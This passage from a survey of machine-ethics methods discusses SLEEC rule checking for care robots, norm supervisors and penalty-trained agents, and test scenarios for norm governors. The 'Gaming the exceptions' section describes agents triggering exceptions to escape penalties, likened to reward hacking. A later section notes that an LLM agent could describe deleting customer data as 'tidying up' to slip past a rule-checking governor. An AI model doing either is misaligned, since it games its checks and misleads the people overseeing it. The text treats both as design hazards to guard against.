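4. If they do, print the history and highlight the clauses responsible.

For R2 and R3, the history would be a fall, a refusal and then an alarm. Someone who has never heard of model checking can read this history and see the problem.

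Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The rules can then always be obeyed together, since a two-minute window never fits inside a one-minute ban. But this is a poor repair, because if the alarm sounds just after the refusal, the robot must wait almost a minute before reporting a possible fire. The shorter ban also protects a user's refusal of help for one minute instead of four. An exception to the ban for smoke would do better on both counts. The paper later describes runtime controls that let a smoke alarm override the refusal, but the revised rules contain no such priority.

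The second, worse defect is that R3 treats an unconscious person, who cannot assent, as though they had refused, and so forbids the call. The car in fog raised the same problem of treating the absence of a "yes" as evidence of a "no". LEGOS-SLEEC can find the defect if somebody has stated that the robot must be able to call for help when the user does not respond. The repair is to apply the ban only if the user is responsive, which requires a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the user answers.

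### What the tools found in larger rule sets

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including the home-care robot, a dressing robot, a hospital triage system and a drone that treats diseased trees. Eight people wrote 233 rules for them: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They reviewed the rules by hand first. The tool then needed between 20 and 50 seconds per system on a laptop, and the writers confirmed these defects:

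| Defect | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable conflict | A rule can never apply without some violation | 0 |
| Situational conflict | Rules clash in particular circumstances | 20 |
| Redundancy | Other rules already imply the rule | 8 |
| Over-restriction | The rules prevent something the system is for | 2 |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow behaviour that somebody had listed as a concern | 38 |

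These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The writers rejected another six reports as spurious, all of them about insufficiency.

The situational conflicts are the best argument for using a tool. Each depended on two or three conditions out of the 20 to 33 that the system could measure, and careful readers had already missed them. But most of the defects were gaps, and the most common repair was to add a rule. LEGOS-SLEEC finds a gap only by comparing the rules with a concern that a person has thought of, so the 38 gaps all relate to concerns that someone already had. It also doesn't search for situational conflicts in which no single response is blocked when the rule begins to apply. The rules may therefore still have gaps or conflicts when the tool reports none.

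All eight rule writers were co-authors of the paper, though the team kept them separate from the people who built the tool. The rule writers estimated that using the tool from the start would have saved them at least ten hours.

Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts in law, ethics, psychology and engineering to write rules for a dressing robot. The researchers added seven rules, bringing the total to 21, and the model checker found three conflicts and six redundancies. The experts accepted all nine findings and ended up with 16 rules. The conflicts arose mainly because different people had written the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities. A similar problem arose when Australian lawyers encoded copyright law.

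The same tools can check a robot's design against the rules. Using them, Getir Yaman and colleagues found that the dressing robot's design broke the rule about abandoned dressing. The design required the robot to call for support within a minute of a fall. The rule allowed two minutes after dressing was abandoned to agree on another attempt, and the checker treated calling for support during that time as forbidden. If a user fell and dressing stopped, the robot could not meet both requirements. A domain expert agreed that the one-minute deadline was too strict, so the engineers were to relax it. This is strange because another rule in the published set requires the robot to call within one minute of a fall if the user assents, and a user who has fallen presumably needs help more than another attempt at dressing. The checker correctly showed that the design and the rule were incompatible,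 but people chose which one to change.

### Robots that carried an ethical layer

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran one of the earliest physical experiments, using small wheeled robots called e-pucks. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a "consequence engine" that intercepts the robot's choice of action and uses an internal model of the robot and its surroundings to predict what each action would lead to. Normally the robot stays away from a hole in the floor. If a "human", played by another e-puck, is heading for the hole, the ethical layer lets the robot drive towards the human. The human's own collision avoidance may then turn it away from the hole.

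The layer made the robot leave its safe course to attempt a rescue. When two humans headed for the hole, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs, including both in 9%, and neither in about 42%. It never fell in itself. The principle was the same in every run, so the difference must come from prediction, timing or the choice of whom to help first, none of which would show up in a check of the rule's text.

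This layer used numbers instead of written norms. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), it scored each action by how close the action would bring the humans and the robot to danger and the robot to its goal, then chose the action with the highest weighted sum. Researchers later replaced the sum with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and who suffered it, which made it possible to verify the system. In a follow-up with two Nao humanoids, described in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), the layer could either prevent an action or force the robot to carry one out.

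In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. Their enforcer monitors the situation, works out which obligations apply, and sends them to the robot as tasks that override its own plans. Unlike the governor that Benzmüller and colleagues proposed, it doesn't assess the robot's intended actions, so a harmful plan that no rule covers would go ahead.

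For the main test, the researchers generated 750 cases with random conditions and fed them to a small wheeled robot in place of its sensor readings. The enforcer returned the expected obligation every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed below about 300 milliseconds for sets of around 300 clauses, which is far larger than any published SLEEC set they compared. The enforcer therefore avoids the serious speed problem that higher-order provers have.

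They also ran one rule on ARI, a humanoid robot. When a patient stops exercising, ARI should show the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, it should offer encouragement or, if it has already done that, ask what the patient wants. If the patient has physical problems, it should suspend the session and alert a nurse. ARI chose the right response for the conditions, but the prototype did not yet implement the time limits.

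The 750 correct answers show that the software applies the rules as written, but the rules themselves have problems. The enforcer considers an "unless" clause only if the conditions of all the earlier clauses are true. This reading comes from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into classical logic. Under the mealtime rule, if the patient isn't ready, the robot reminds them to eat, unless they are asleep, in which case it wakes them gently, unless they are in REM sleep, in which case it lets them sleep and informs the nurse, unless they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), in which case it alerts the nurse. As the enforcer reads it, the last clause protects only patients in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk just gets a reminder to eat. Most people would expect the clause to protect every patient at risk.

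Under the exercise rule, similarly, the robot shows the next exercise to a patient who completes every repetition and then feels ill. De Sanctis and colleagues partly intended this, so that the robot would not interrupt sessions needlessly, and they leave severe problems to its ordinary program. The language described by Calinescu and colleagues appears instead to give priority to the outermost applicable clause. The same English sentence can therefore lead a robot to call a nurse on one system but not on another.

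The rule for starting a session with a privacy-minded patient in a warm room also appears to contain a mistake. As printed, the rule has the robot ask for permission to keep the door open only if it has already asked. Otherwise, the robot does nothing.

The tests could not have exposed faults of this kind because the researchers derived the expected answers from the rules. Four experts reviewed the set. All were academics in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC methods, whereas a nurse might have asked about the patient who is awake.

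### Norms that change with the room

Social norms depend on where people are, which is a further difficulty for a fixed list of rules. Talking is fine in a kitchen but not in a quiet ward, so a robot that works in both needs to know which one it is in. De Sanctis and colleagues give each rule an optional scope, such as "mealtime" or "hospital", and the rule does not apply outside that scope. This keeps a rule set manageable as long as its writers can list the relevant contexts in advance.

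*What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) tests a robot that learns norms on site instead. A Pepper humanoid guessed what kind of place it was in, and a human partner gave it the correct label. The robot then spent about ten seconds asking three questions about what was allowed there. Across five kinds of place, it stored each permission with a range of uncertainty and revised that range as it received new answers. One answer was that even quiet talk was not allowed in the first library, though a general rule for libraries might well have permitted it.

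The experiment shows that a robot can collect such norms quickly and keep those it learned earlier. It did little to test whether the norms were right, since the experimenter supplied the answers, drawing on previous studies of how people learn norms. Pepper didn't act on the norms, because the researchers left reasoning with them to future work. A care home that used this method would have to decide whose answer counts when a resident, a nurse and a visitor disagree. If the robot changed its rules after each answer, someone would also have to rerun the conflict checks, because a new permission can conflict with an earlier ban.

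The home-care robot's rule R1 forbids it to interrupt a user who is occupied, but people differ about whether watching television counts. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose using fuzzy logic for SLEEC rules, so that a condition can be true to a degree. This suits conditions such as "occupied" and "distressed" better than a sharp boundary does, although the robot must still decide whether to interrupt.

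### Constitutions in plain language

Google DeepMind's alternative replaces the formal language with a "constitution" of ordinary sentences, written by people or a language model. A model then uses the constitution to judge what the robot should do. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the familiar example, and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) names its benchmark, ASIMOV, after their author. The paper compares many constitutions, some written by people and others generated automatically, and also uses a program to amend them. Amending one generated constitution raised the share of the model's judgements that agreed with the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%.

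The 80.6% score cannot be compared directly with the 750 correct answers out of 750, because the first measures how well a model's judgement matches an outside standard of acceptable behaviour across a wide range of situations, while the second measures how well a program follows its own nine rules. No published result shows how often those nine rules would agree with people's judgement in a real rehabilitation centre, but the case of the patient at risk of hypoglycaemia means that they would not always agree. The constitution's score dates from March 2025, and models have improved greatly since, but an error rate of about one in five is far too high for a robot that decides whether to call an ambulance.

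The constitution clearly covers more situations than SLEEC rules do. A sentence such as "do not embarrass the person you are caring for" applies to situations involving curtains, bathrooms and visitors even if nobody has listed them. A SLEEC rule applies only when somebody has written a trigger for the situation, and the 38 gaps that Feng and colleagues found show that careful people often fail to write one. Calinescu and colleagues accept this limit and cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance.

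Formal rules, however, are more precise than a constitution. "Call within two minutes" has one meaning, and a tool can detect that it conflicts with a four-minute ban. A constitution can contain the same sentence, but nothing guarantees that the model will apply it in the same way when the user is also crying or the kettle is boiling over. As with the cars, though, formal rules do not make the sensor data more precise.

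A constitution is easier to read than a set of formal rules, but its effects are harder to check. A resident's family can read a constitution in a few minutes, whereas the mealtime rule misleads a reader who doesn't know how the enforcer nests its exceptions. But an auditor can calculate exactly when that rule alerts the nurse, and can recheck the whole set in under a minute after a correction. With a constitution, the auditor has to estimate the model's verdicts by running it on many cases, and has to test it again after every amendment because changing one sentence could alter verdicts anywhere.

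Developers can use both formal rules and language models. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) already uses a language model to explain a model checker's counterexamples in ordinary English. A language model could also suggest concerns that the rule writers had missed, which would address the most common defect in their rule sets. In the robot itself, it makes sense to write formal rules for the few duties with deadlines and serious consequences, such as calling for help, and leave manners to the language model. Neither method fully suits the man who doesn't want his daughter called. A SLEEC rule can be checked but will expire, and although a constitution can state his wish exactly, nobody can prove that the robot will respect it.

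## Choosing an action when norms constrain a planner or a learned policy

The SLEEC tools can detect that two rules will conflict, but a machine already facing a conflict still has to choose an action. A governor that only classifies actions as forbidden or permitted can't help it choose when every available action is forbidden.

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give the example of a driverless car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. The car must move right to make way, but there is a cyclist on its right, and another norm forbids moving right in that case. Failing to make way has a weight of 1, and moving towards the cyclist has a weight of 2.

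Designers could filter out forbidden actions, rank the violations, or train the car with penalties. For the training row in the table below, suppose the car earns 15 points for moving right, because this also saves time, but loses 20 points for moving towards the cyclist and 10 for failing to make way.

| Design | Moving right | Staying in lane | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, norms not ranked | 1 norm kept, 1 broken: 0 | 1 norm kept, 1 broken: 0 | Tie, so the learned policy decides |
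| Filter, cyclist norm has priority | Forbidden | Allowed | Stay |
| Ranking by weight | Costs 2 | Costs 1 | Stay |
| Training with penalties | 15 − 20 = −5 | −10 | Move right |

The training penalties have the same 2:1 ratio as the weights, but the added points for saving time lead the car to learn to move towards the cyclist. It would learn to stay in its lane only if the penalty for moving towards the cyclist were more than 25 points.

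### Filtering out forbidden actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy, which picks an action for each situation. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put a governor in front of a policy that has finished training. At every step, it works as follows:

1. The agent reports its situation and the actions open to it.
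2. A translator turns the report into facts and adds rules that connect concrete moves to the norms.
3. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic derives what is obligatory and what is forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the policy picks its favourite from the rest.
5. If no action is left, the supervisor scores each one by the number of norms it keeps minus the number it breaks, and the policy picks from those with the highest score.

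The score in the last step counts norms without weighing their importance. An action that breaks one serious norm and keeps two trivial ones scores 1, so it beats an action that does the reverse, which scores −1.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player's character eats pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts, but after a special "power pellet" the ghosts become scared and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids this. Pac-Man can't predict where a ghost will go, so the encoding counts any move to within one cell of a scared ghost as eating it. The researchers used a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts and ran 100 games under each set of norms:

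| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 blue, 0.81 orange |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0 blue, 0 orange |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 blue, 0.79 orange |
| Eat no blue ghosts, and keep away from danger spots | 87% | 1,336 | 0 blue, 0.88 orange |

The supervisor clearly works, but it checks only one move ahead. Pac-Man can walk lawfully into a corridor and find a scared ghost on each side, with no lawful move left. He can also eat a power pellet and a ghost in the same move. The ghost isn't scared yet when the supervisor checks that move, so the ban doesn't apply. The supervisor logs every violation, and the researchers used these logs to identify four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They added a norm that keeps him away from those places when a ghost is near (last row of the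 table).

They report that this norm eliminated the violations, but the drop was only from one violation in 100 games to none in 100 games. If the true rate had stayed at one per 100 games, 100 games without a violation would still happen more than a third of the time. The perfect result for the stricter ban may also be partly luck, because a later test of the supervisor found averages of 0.02 and 0.04 violations per game.

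The car can get into the same kind of trap. While the siren is still some way off, no norm forbids the car to draw level with the cyclist. If it does, it has no lawful option a few seconds later, whereas a car that had dropped back could have moved over behind the bicycle. An encoder can add a norm against drawing level with cyclists when a siren is approaching, but someone has to discover each trap first. The violation log makes this easy in a game, but for cars on the road, engineers would have to find the traps in simulation.

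A filter's advantage is that its norms are separate from the policy. Neufeld and colleagues changed Pac-Man's diet and added the danger spots without retraining the policy, and a car company could respond to a new traffic law in the same way.

### Ranking whole outcomes

A planner that compares complete outcomes can avoid such traps, as long as it predicts those outcomes correctly. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed one way to compare them in 2019, for self-driving cars developed at the company nuTonomy. In their "rulebook", each rule gives each outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome respects the rule and grows with the severity of the violation. The designers rank the rules, though they may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked one.

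In the road example, a rulebook that puts the cyclist first gives the same result as the weights of 1 and 2. The two methods differ when small violations add up. Suppose that staying in the lane would also block a junction and a bus stop, each with a weight of 1. Staying now has a total weight of 3 and moving right still has a weight of 2, so a car that adds up weights moves towards the cyclist. A car with the rulebook stays in its lane however many minor rules it breaks. This seems right for cyclists, but it makes the order of the rules extremely important, because the slightest improvement on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. If the designers leave two rules unranked, the planner may be unable to compare two outcomes.

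Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, add up penalties instead. They write norms in a policy language that allows exceptions and priorities, and assign penalty points to each prohibition or obligation. A program translates these into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver searches for solutions that satisfy a set of rules. The solver can then find the best plan and list the norms that the plan breaks, with the points for each.

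The traffic domain is a small town with 14 locations. The penalty is 2 points for rolling over a stop sign, 3 for entering a closed road or crossing on red, and 1 to 3 for speeding. Driving between two neighbouring locations takes 5 time units at more than 55 mph, 10 at medium speeds and 15 at up to 35 mph, while stopping takes 2. In non-emergency mode, the planner minimises penalties first and time second. In emergency mode, it reverses this order of priority.

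In one scenario, the car has to cross town while a school bus is stopped on one of the roads. The non-emergency plan takes 67 time units. It follows a longer route, stops for the bus and breaks no rules. The emergency plan takes 30 time units and incurs 15 penalty points, with 3 for ignoring a "Do not enter" sign and 3 for speeding on each of four roads. At one point the car drives at 85 mph where the limit is 25.

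Because emergency planning ranks time above penalty points, no penalty total can rule out a plan that runs somebody over. Tummala and Inclezan therefore give the rules about pedestrians and school buses a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, and have the solver reject every plan that incurs it. If every plan would harm someone, the designers can replace this ban with an instruction to minimise such violations before anything else.

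The emergency plan is still alarming in another scenario, where pedestrians are crossing at the next junction. The car drives towards them at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone, stops at the junction, and then continues at 45 mph in a 15 mph zone. Tummala and Inclezan present the stop as evidence that their design protects people, and it does obey the rule as written. But under the rules, speeding towards a crossing is no worse than speeding along an empty road. The penalty for speeding also stops rising at 20 mph over the limit, so driving at 85 mph in the 25 mph zone incurs the same penalty as driving at 45.

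A longer scale of penalties would help with the speeding, but somebody would still have to decide how much time a violation is worth. Tummala and Inclezan leave the numbers to experts in ethics and traffic regulation. They also suggest a mode that minimises penalties within a time limit, which is easier to justify because a driver taking someone to hospital may know when they have to arrive but not how many minutes they would need to save to warrant running a red light.

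The planner is too slow for split-second decisions, though it may be fast enough for choosing a route. With six possible speeds, the solver needed about 4 to 6 seconds per scenario on an ordinary computer, and with eleven it needed 13 to 19. The planner also receives the movements of pedestrians and buses in advance, which no real car does.

### Training with penalties

Reinforcement learning can cope with uncertain surroundings because the agent experiences them many times during training. The norms have to be part of that training too. One method, the restraining bolt, originally gave the agent extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfied a formula in temporal logic. This creates a perverse incentive when the formula expresses a norm. A car that isn't near any cyclist is complying with a norm about cyclists, so it could collect reward by driving around for as long as possible. Neufeld,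 Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, changed the method to punish violations instead.

A norm might require the car to make way within five seconds of detecting a siren. A program compiles the violation ("siren, and then no move to the right before the deadline") into an automaton, a machine with a few states such as "no siren", "duty pending" and "violated". The automaton updates its state as the car drives. When it reaches "violated", the car loses a fixed number of points and the automaton resets. The car also receives the automaton's current state as an input, so it can learn to behave differently when a duty is pending. If several norms apply, the car's reward at each step is its ordinary reward minus the penalty for each norm it has just violated.

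Choosing the penalties is the hard part, and the 2024 version did it by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treat each norm as a separate objective, which lets them calculate penalties that enforce a strict ranking. The calculation needed up to 256 GB of memory for just two norms.

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out that a strict ranking is often undesirable anyway. If avoiding collisions comes first, a driverless car should never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. Penalties avoid this problem by allowing trade-offs. Suppose a trip earns 10 points and carries a one-in-a-million risk of a collision. With a penalty of a million points, the expected loss is 1 point, so the car drives. People treat the risk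 the same way, but it means that a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any violation.

The 2026 paper searches for penalties by training many agents and comparing their behaviour. Its scoring formula gives more weight to higher-priority norms, but allows slightly more violations of a high-priority norm in return for far fewer of a low-priority one. Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a smaller Pac-Man maze, using neural networks and two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. After training with the vegan norm, they ate about 0.009 per game with DQN and 0.005 with PPO. These figures are much more reliable than the supervisor's because each is an average over 200,000 games. They are also lower than the supervisor's 0.02 and 0.04 per game, even though the supervisor was tested in a larger maze, where ghosts are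 easier to avoid. One likely reason is that a trained agent learns to stay out of traps.

Conflicting norms were harder. In one test, the agents had to eat a ghost before their score reached 100, and this duty outranked the ban on eating ghosts. The ideal agent would eat exactly one ghost per game. Both algorithms trained with the same penalties, which the search had tuned for PPO:

| | PPO | DQN |
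|---|---|---|
| Games in which the agent failed to eat a ghost in time | 4% | 41% |
| Violations of the ban per game | 1.03 | 0.09 |
| Games won | 82% | 18% |

Under identical norms and penalties, one agent mostly did what the designers wanted and the other mostly lost. When agents had to learn from images of the maze instead of a list of its features, training with conflicting norms produced no good policies. Testing is therefore the only way to find out what an agent has learned from the norms its designers wrote, and even 200,000 games show little about how it would behave in a maze with a different layout.

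Changing a norm also takes a lot of computing time. Training one policy for the conflict took about five hours on one processor core, and the search for penalties used 100 trials with five policies each, or roughly 2,500 core-hours. By contrast, an encoder can change a rule in the normative supervisor with a text editor.

A sensible design might combine training to keep the agent out of traps with a filter to catch its remaining violations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) tests agents with the supervisor switched on in some games, but only in a tiny maze with one ghost. The norm there is that Pac-Man must be "benevolent", and eating a person isn't benevolent. This protects ghosts only if the encoder also classifies them as persons.

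### Gaming the exceptions

Alcaraz's "Pinocchio" pipeline adds a further step to training. Before the agent receives any penalty, the stakeholders' avatars argue about whether the norm applies in the current situation, and one argument can restore the norm by defeating an exception to it. The thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts such arguments from data, so people don't have to write them all by hand. In the taxi simulations, Alcaraz measured reward and violations during training, using both a strict ranking of objectives and a variant that allows some tolerance.

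While developing the pipeline, Alcaraz noticed that a learning agent can gain by bringing about an exception that cancels a penalty. Suppose a taxi may exceed the speed limit when it carries a sick passenger. A taxi that earns more by driving fast has a reason to look for sick passengers, or to treat healthy ones as sick. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The thesis tests countermeasures in cases that differ in whether the agent caused the exception and whether it could have reached its goal while complying fully.

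Raising the penalty doesn't prevent norm avoidance, because the agent never violates the norm. A filter doesn't prevent it either, because each action is lawful when the agent takes it. Designers have to distinguish exceptions that arise independently of the agent from those the agent creates. Human law often does this, for example by denying a plea of self-defence to someone who provoked the attack.

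### When the car cannot rule out a cyclist

So far, the car has known that the cyclist is there. Now suppose that its camera is dirty and it can't tell. Engesser and Ciabattoni designed their logic for such cases. It is a "doxastic" logic, meaning that it represents beliefs, and it distinguishes two norms that look alike in English:

- Do not move right if you *believe* that there is a cyclist.
- Do not move right if you *cannot rule out* that there is a cyclist.

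With a dirty camera, only the second norm applies.

If the norm refers to the cyclist rather than to the car's beliefs, the car compares the worst case of each action. Staying in the lane carries a certain penalty of 1 for failing to make way. Moving right carries a penalty of 2 if there is a cyclist and none if there isn't, so its worst case is 2 and the car stays in the lane. If the road is in fact clear, moving right would have been the correct choice, although staying was right given what the car believed.

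Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging over the possibilities because they need not be equally likely. That is a good reason when the car has no probabilities, but perception software often supplies them. If *p* is the probability of a cyclist, moving right has an expected penalty of 2*p*, which is less than 1 whenever *p* is below one half. A car that used averages would therefore move right even with a 40% chance of a cyclist there, which is far too dangerous. Using worst cases instead would make the car block an ambulance over a chance of one in a billion. With averages, the designers could at least correct the weights. If the penalty for moving towards a cyclist were 100 instead of 2, the car would move over only when the probability was below 1%.

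Engesser and Ciabattoni also show how to avoid the conflict by rewriting the norms in terms of beliefs. The car must move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist. It must not move right if it cannot rule out a cyclist. These conditions can't both hold, so the car can always obey both norms. They prove that if every norm depends only on the car's own beliefs and choices, the car can calculate the exact penalty for each option. If its beliefs are also true, the option it judges best is actually the best.

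The rewritten norms reduce a car's obligations when its sensors are poor. For example, a car with a dirty camera has no duty to make way for ambulances, so the norms would also need to require keeping the camera clean. Someone also has to decide how low the estimated probability of a cyclist must be before the car may "rule out" one, since a detector's estimate rarely falls to exactly zero.

For norms in this form, a program can translate the decision into weighted MaxSAT, a standard problem in which a solver satisfies all the hard constraints and minimizes the total weight of the soft constraints it violates. Mature solvers exist, but Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, so its speed on realistic sets of norms is unknown.

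### Learning the norm from other drivers

All of these designs need somebody to write the norms first. Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, tries to learn a norm from people who obey it. The method starts from possible worlds, as standard deontic logic does, but training adjusts the strength of each link between two worlds, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how far the move from one to the other is permitted.

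Suppose a car is waiting at a red light and the model initially gives driving through a permission degree of 0.6. The written rule "if the light is red, do not move" requires the car to stay still in every permitted next situation, so the rule holds only to degree 0.4. The shortfall of 0.6 counts as an error, which training reduces by lowering the permission to about 0.03.

The main test involves a pedestrian crossing with traffic lights. Under the hidden norm, a car may enter the crossing only on green, with no pedestrian closer than 3 metres and no emergency vehicle, and it must not stop there. The model is given examples from 300 simulated drivers who all comply. But pedestrians in these examples cross only when the drivers' light is red, so no example shows what a driver does on green when someone is in the way.

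Trained on the examples alone, a neural network never objected to a car that entered on green with a pedestrian on the crossing. It had learned that green means go. Sulc then added one written rule, "never be on the crosswalk with a pedestrian on it", in two different ways:

| | Examples only | Rule added as a filter | Rule included in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, pedestrian on the crossing | 0% | 100% | 100% |
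| Violations caught, pedestrian 1–2 metres away | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Lawful waiting wrongly flagged | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Law-abiding drivers wrongly flagged | 38% | 38% | 20% |

The filter blocked the dangerous move but left the car with no other move, because no driver in the examples had waited at a green light. The version in the last column avoids this by adding a second principle, that some move is always permitted, which is the condition behind axiom D of standard deontic logic. If the rule forbids entering the crossing, waiting is the only move left, so the model permits it even though no example shows it.

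This is an elegant use of an old axiom, but the learned norm is far from good enough for a car. It misses about 70% of the violations in which a pedestrian is a step or two from the crossing, a figure that varied widely between training runs. It also flags one in five law-abiding drivers. Sulc presents the study as an illustration, not a benchmark, and notes that a simple list of the moves drivers made does just as well in situations close to those observed. The result also depends on the drivers being law-abiding, which real traffic would not guarantee.

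### A layer over language models

Sulc also puts a logical layer over language models that review code changes. Each model classifies a change as correct or as having a particular kind of bug. A fixed rule outside the models then accepts the change if the classifications leave "correct" as the only possibility, rejects it if they leave only bugs, and otherwise sends it to a more expensive model.

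This rule is about whether the code works, not what anyone may do, but a set of norms could fill the same role. The result would be the LogiKEy governor with a language model as the planner, proposing actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Such a governor could not work exactly like the normative supervisor. Pac-Man has five possible moves, so the supervisor can score them all and find the least bad. A language model can propose countless actions, so the governor can only accept or reject each proposal and perhaps request another. If every proposal breaks a norm, the governor has no complete list of actions from which to choose the least bad.

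The governor also needs atomic propositions for its rules to refer to. Sulc's reviewers choose from a short list of answers, which makes their reports easy to use in a logic. But an agent that describes its plans in ordinary English could call deleting a customer database "tidying up", and the governor would then fail to apply a rule against deleting customer data. The governor should therefore check the command the agent is about to run rather than the agent's description of it.

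## Libraries of test scenarios for norms

It is hard to tell which governor works best, because each team has tested its own design on its own examples. The normative supervisor was tested on Pac-Man, the planner with penalty points on driving around a small town, and Alcaraz's agent on driving a simulated taxi. A shared library of norm scenarios would let people run different governors on the same cases and compare the verdicts.

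Developers of theorem provers had a similar problem before the first release of TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers) in 1993. According to TPTP's manual, some researchers rearranged a problem to suit their prover, left out irrelevant formulas or added helpful ones, and still reported the result under the problem's usual name. Norm examples change in the same way. The 2019 marijuana example runs on the 2023 Jiminy advisor only if somebody rewrites the parents' norm, which makes it a different test.

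### What a scenario must contain

A problem for a theorem prover needs only some premises and a statement to prove. A governor also depends on legal sources, sensors and human judgement, so a scenario for testing one needs more:

- The norms in their original wording, with the country, the date and the place in the legal text. Without the wording, nobody can catch an encoding that is narrower than the law, as some of the AI Act rules were.
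- The facts, each marked as true, false or unknown. Without "unknown", no scenario can test what a car does in fog.
- The queries, including some that have nothing to do with the case. An unrelated statement exposed the flaw in Carmo and Jones's logic.
- The expected verdict on each query. "The norms do not settle this" has to be one of the options.
- The reason for each verdict, naming the norm and the facts it depends on. Otherwise, a governor can get a yes-or-no question right by luck.
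- A record of who judged the case and where they disagreed.

The verdicts should not depend on a particular logic, since one purpose of the library is to compare logics. *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning (extended version)* (Steen and Fuenmayor, 2022) offers a way to keep the norms independent of any one logic too. LegalRuleML is a file format for legal norms that can follow the structure of the original text and is designed to leave the choice of logic open. Steen and Fuenmayor translate part of it into an intermediate language, from which a program generates versions in three deontic logics. A library could store each set of norms once in such a language and test every logic against the same verdicts.

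### One scenario in three versions

A scenario for a driverless car in Britain could use the rule from the traffic sign regulations that a car must keep a solid white line on its right, unless crossing is safe and is necessary for a listed reason. Suppose the manufacturer adds two norms: a car that has crossed unlawfully must report this, and a car that has not must not send a report. In every version below, nothing is coming the other way for 400 metres, the car cannot pass the van without crossing the line, and no listed reason applies unless the table mentions one.

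| | Base case | Exception added | Violation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The car is behind a van moving at 15 mph | The car is behind a van that has stopped to unload | The van is moving at 15 mph, and the car has already crossed the line and is beside it |
| Proposed action | Cross the line and pass | Cross the line and pass | Stay on the wrong side for another kilometre |
| Is the action forbidden? | Yes | No | Yes |
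| Reason | Passing a moving van is not a listed reason | Passing a stationary vehicle is a listed reason, and crossing is safe and necessary | The duty to keep the line on the right still applies |
| Must the car send a report? | No, it must not | No, it must not | Yes, because it has crossed unlawfully |
| Must the car sound its horn? | No, no norm requires it | No, no norm requires it | No, no norm requires it |
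| Open to dispute | Nothing obvious | Whether the car may wait behind the van instead | Whether the car should drop back or finish passing |

A lawyer would have to confirm these verdicts, and the last row may need more than one. The regulations also forbid stopping beside the line unless the driver cannot go on. One lawyer could argue that a car allowed to pass the van can go on, so waiting behind it might be illegal. Another could reply that being allowed to pass does not mean the car must. The scenario should record both answers with their reasons. In the violation case, the wording of the regulations does not settle whether dropping back or finishing the pass is better, and the safer choice depends on speeds and distances.

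The three versions reveal different faults. A governor that blocks every action gives the right answer about crossing in the base case, but fails when the van has stopped. A governor that uses standard deontic logic, with the norms encoded like those in the data-protection example, derives a contradiction in the violation case and concludes that the car must sound its horn. System E avoids the contradiction, but answers the question about the report wrongly unless the query mentions the violation.

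Test authors can add more versions with little effort. If "safe" and "necessary for a listed reason" can each be true, false or unknown, nine cases cover every combination.

### The paradoxes and the LogiKEy files

The oldest test cases are the paradoxes of deontic logic, such as the gentle murder and Chisholm's example of the neighbours. Each has a few sentences and some expectations about them. Steen and Fuenmayor encode Chisholm's sentences in four ways, and only the dyadic encoding keeps them both consistent and independent of each other.

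These cases isolate single faults well, but everyone who designs a deontic logic already knows them. Steen and Fuenmayor describe a cat-and-mouse game in which logicians build systems to avoid the known paradoxes and critics then find new ones. Passing the known cases is therefore weak evidence that a logic will handle a new one.

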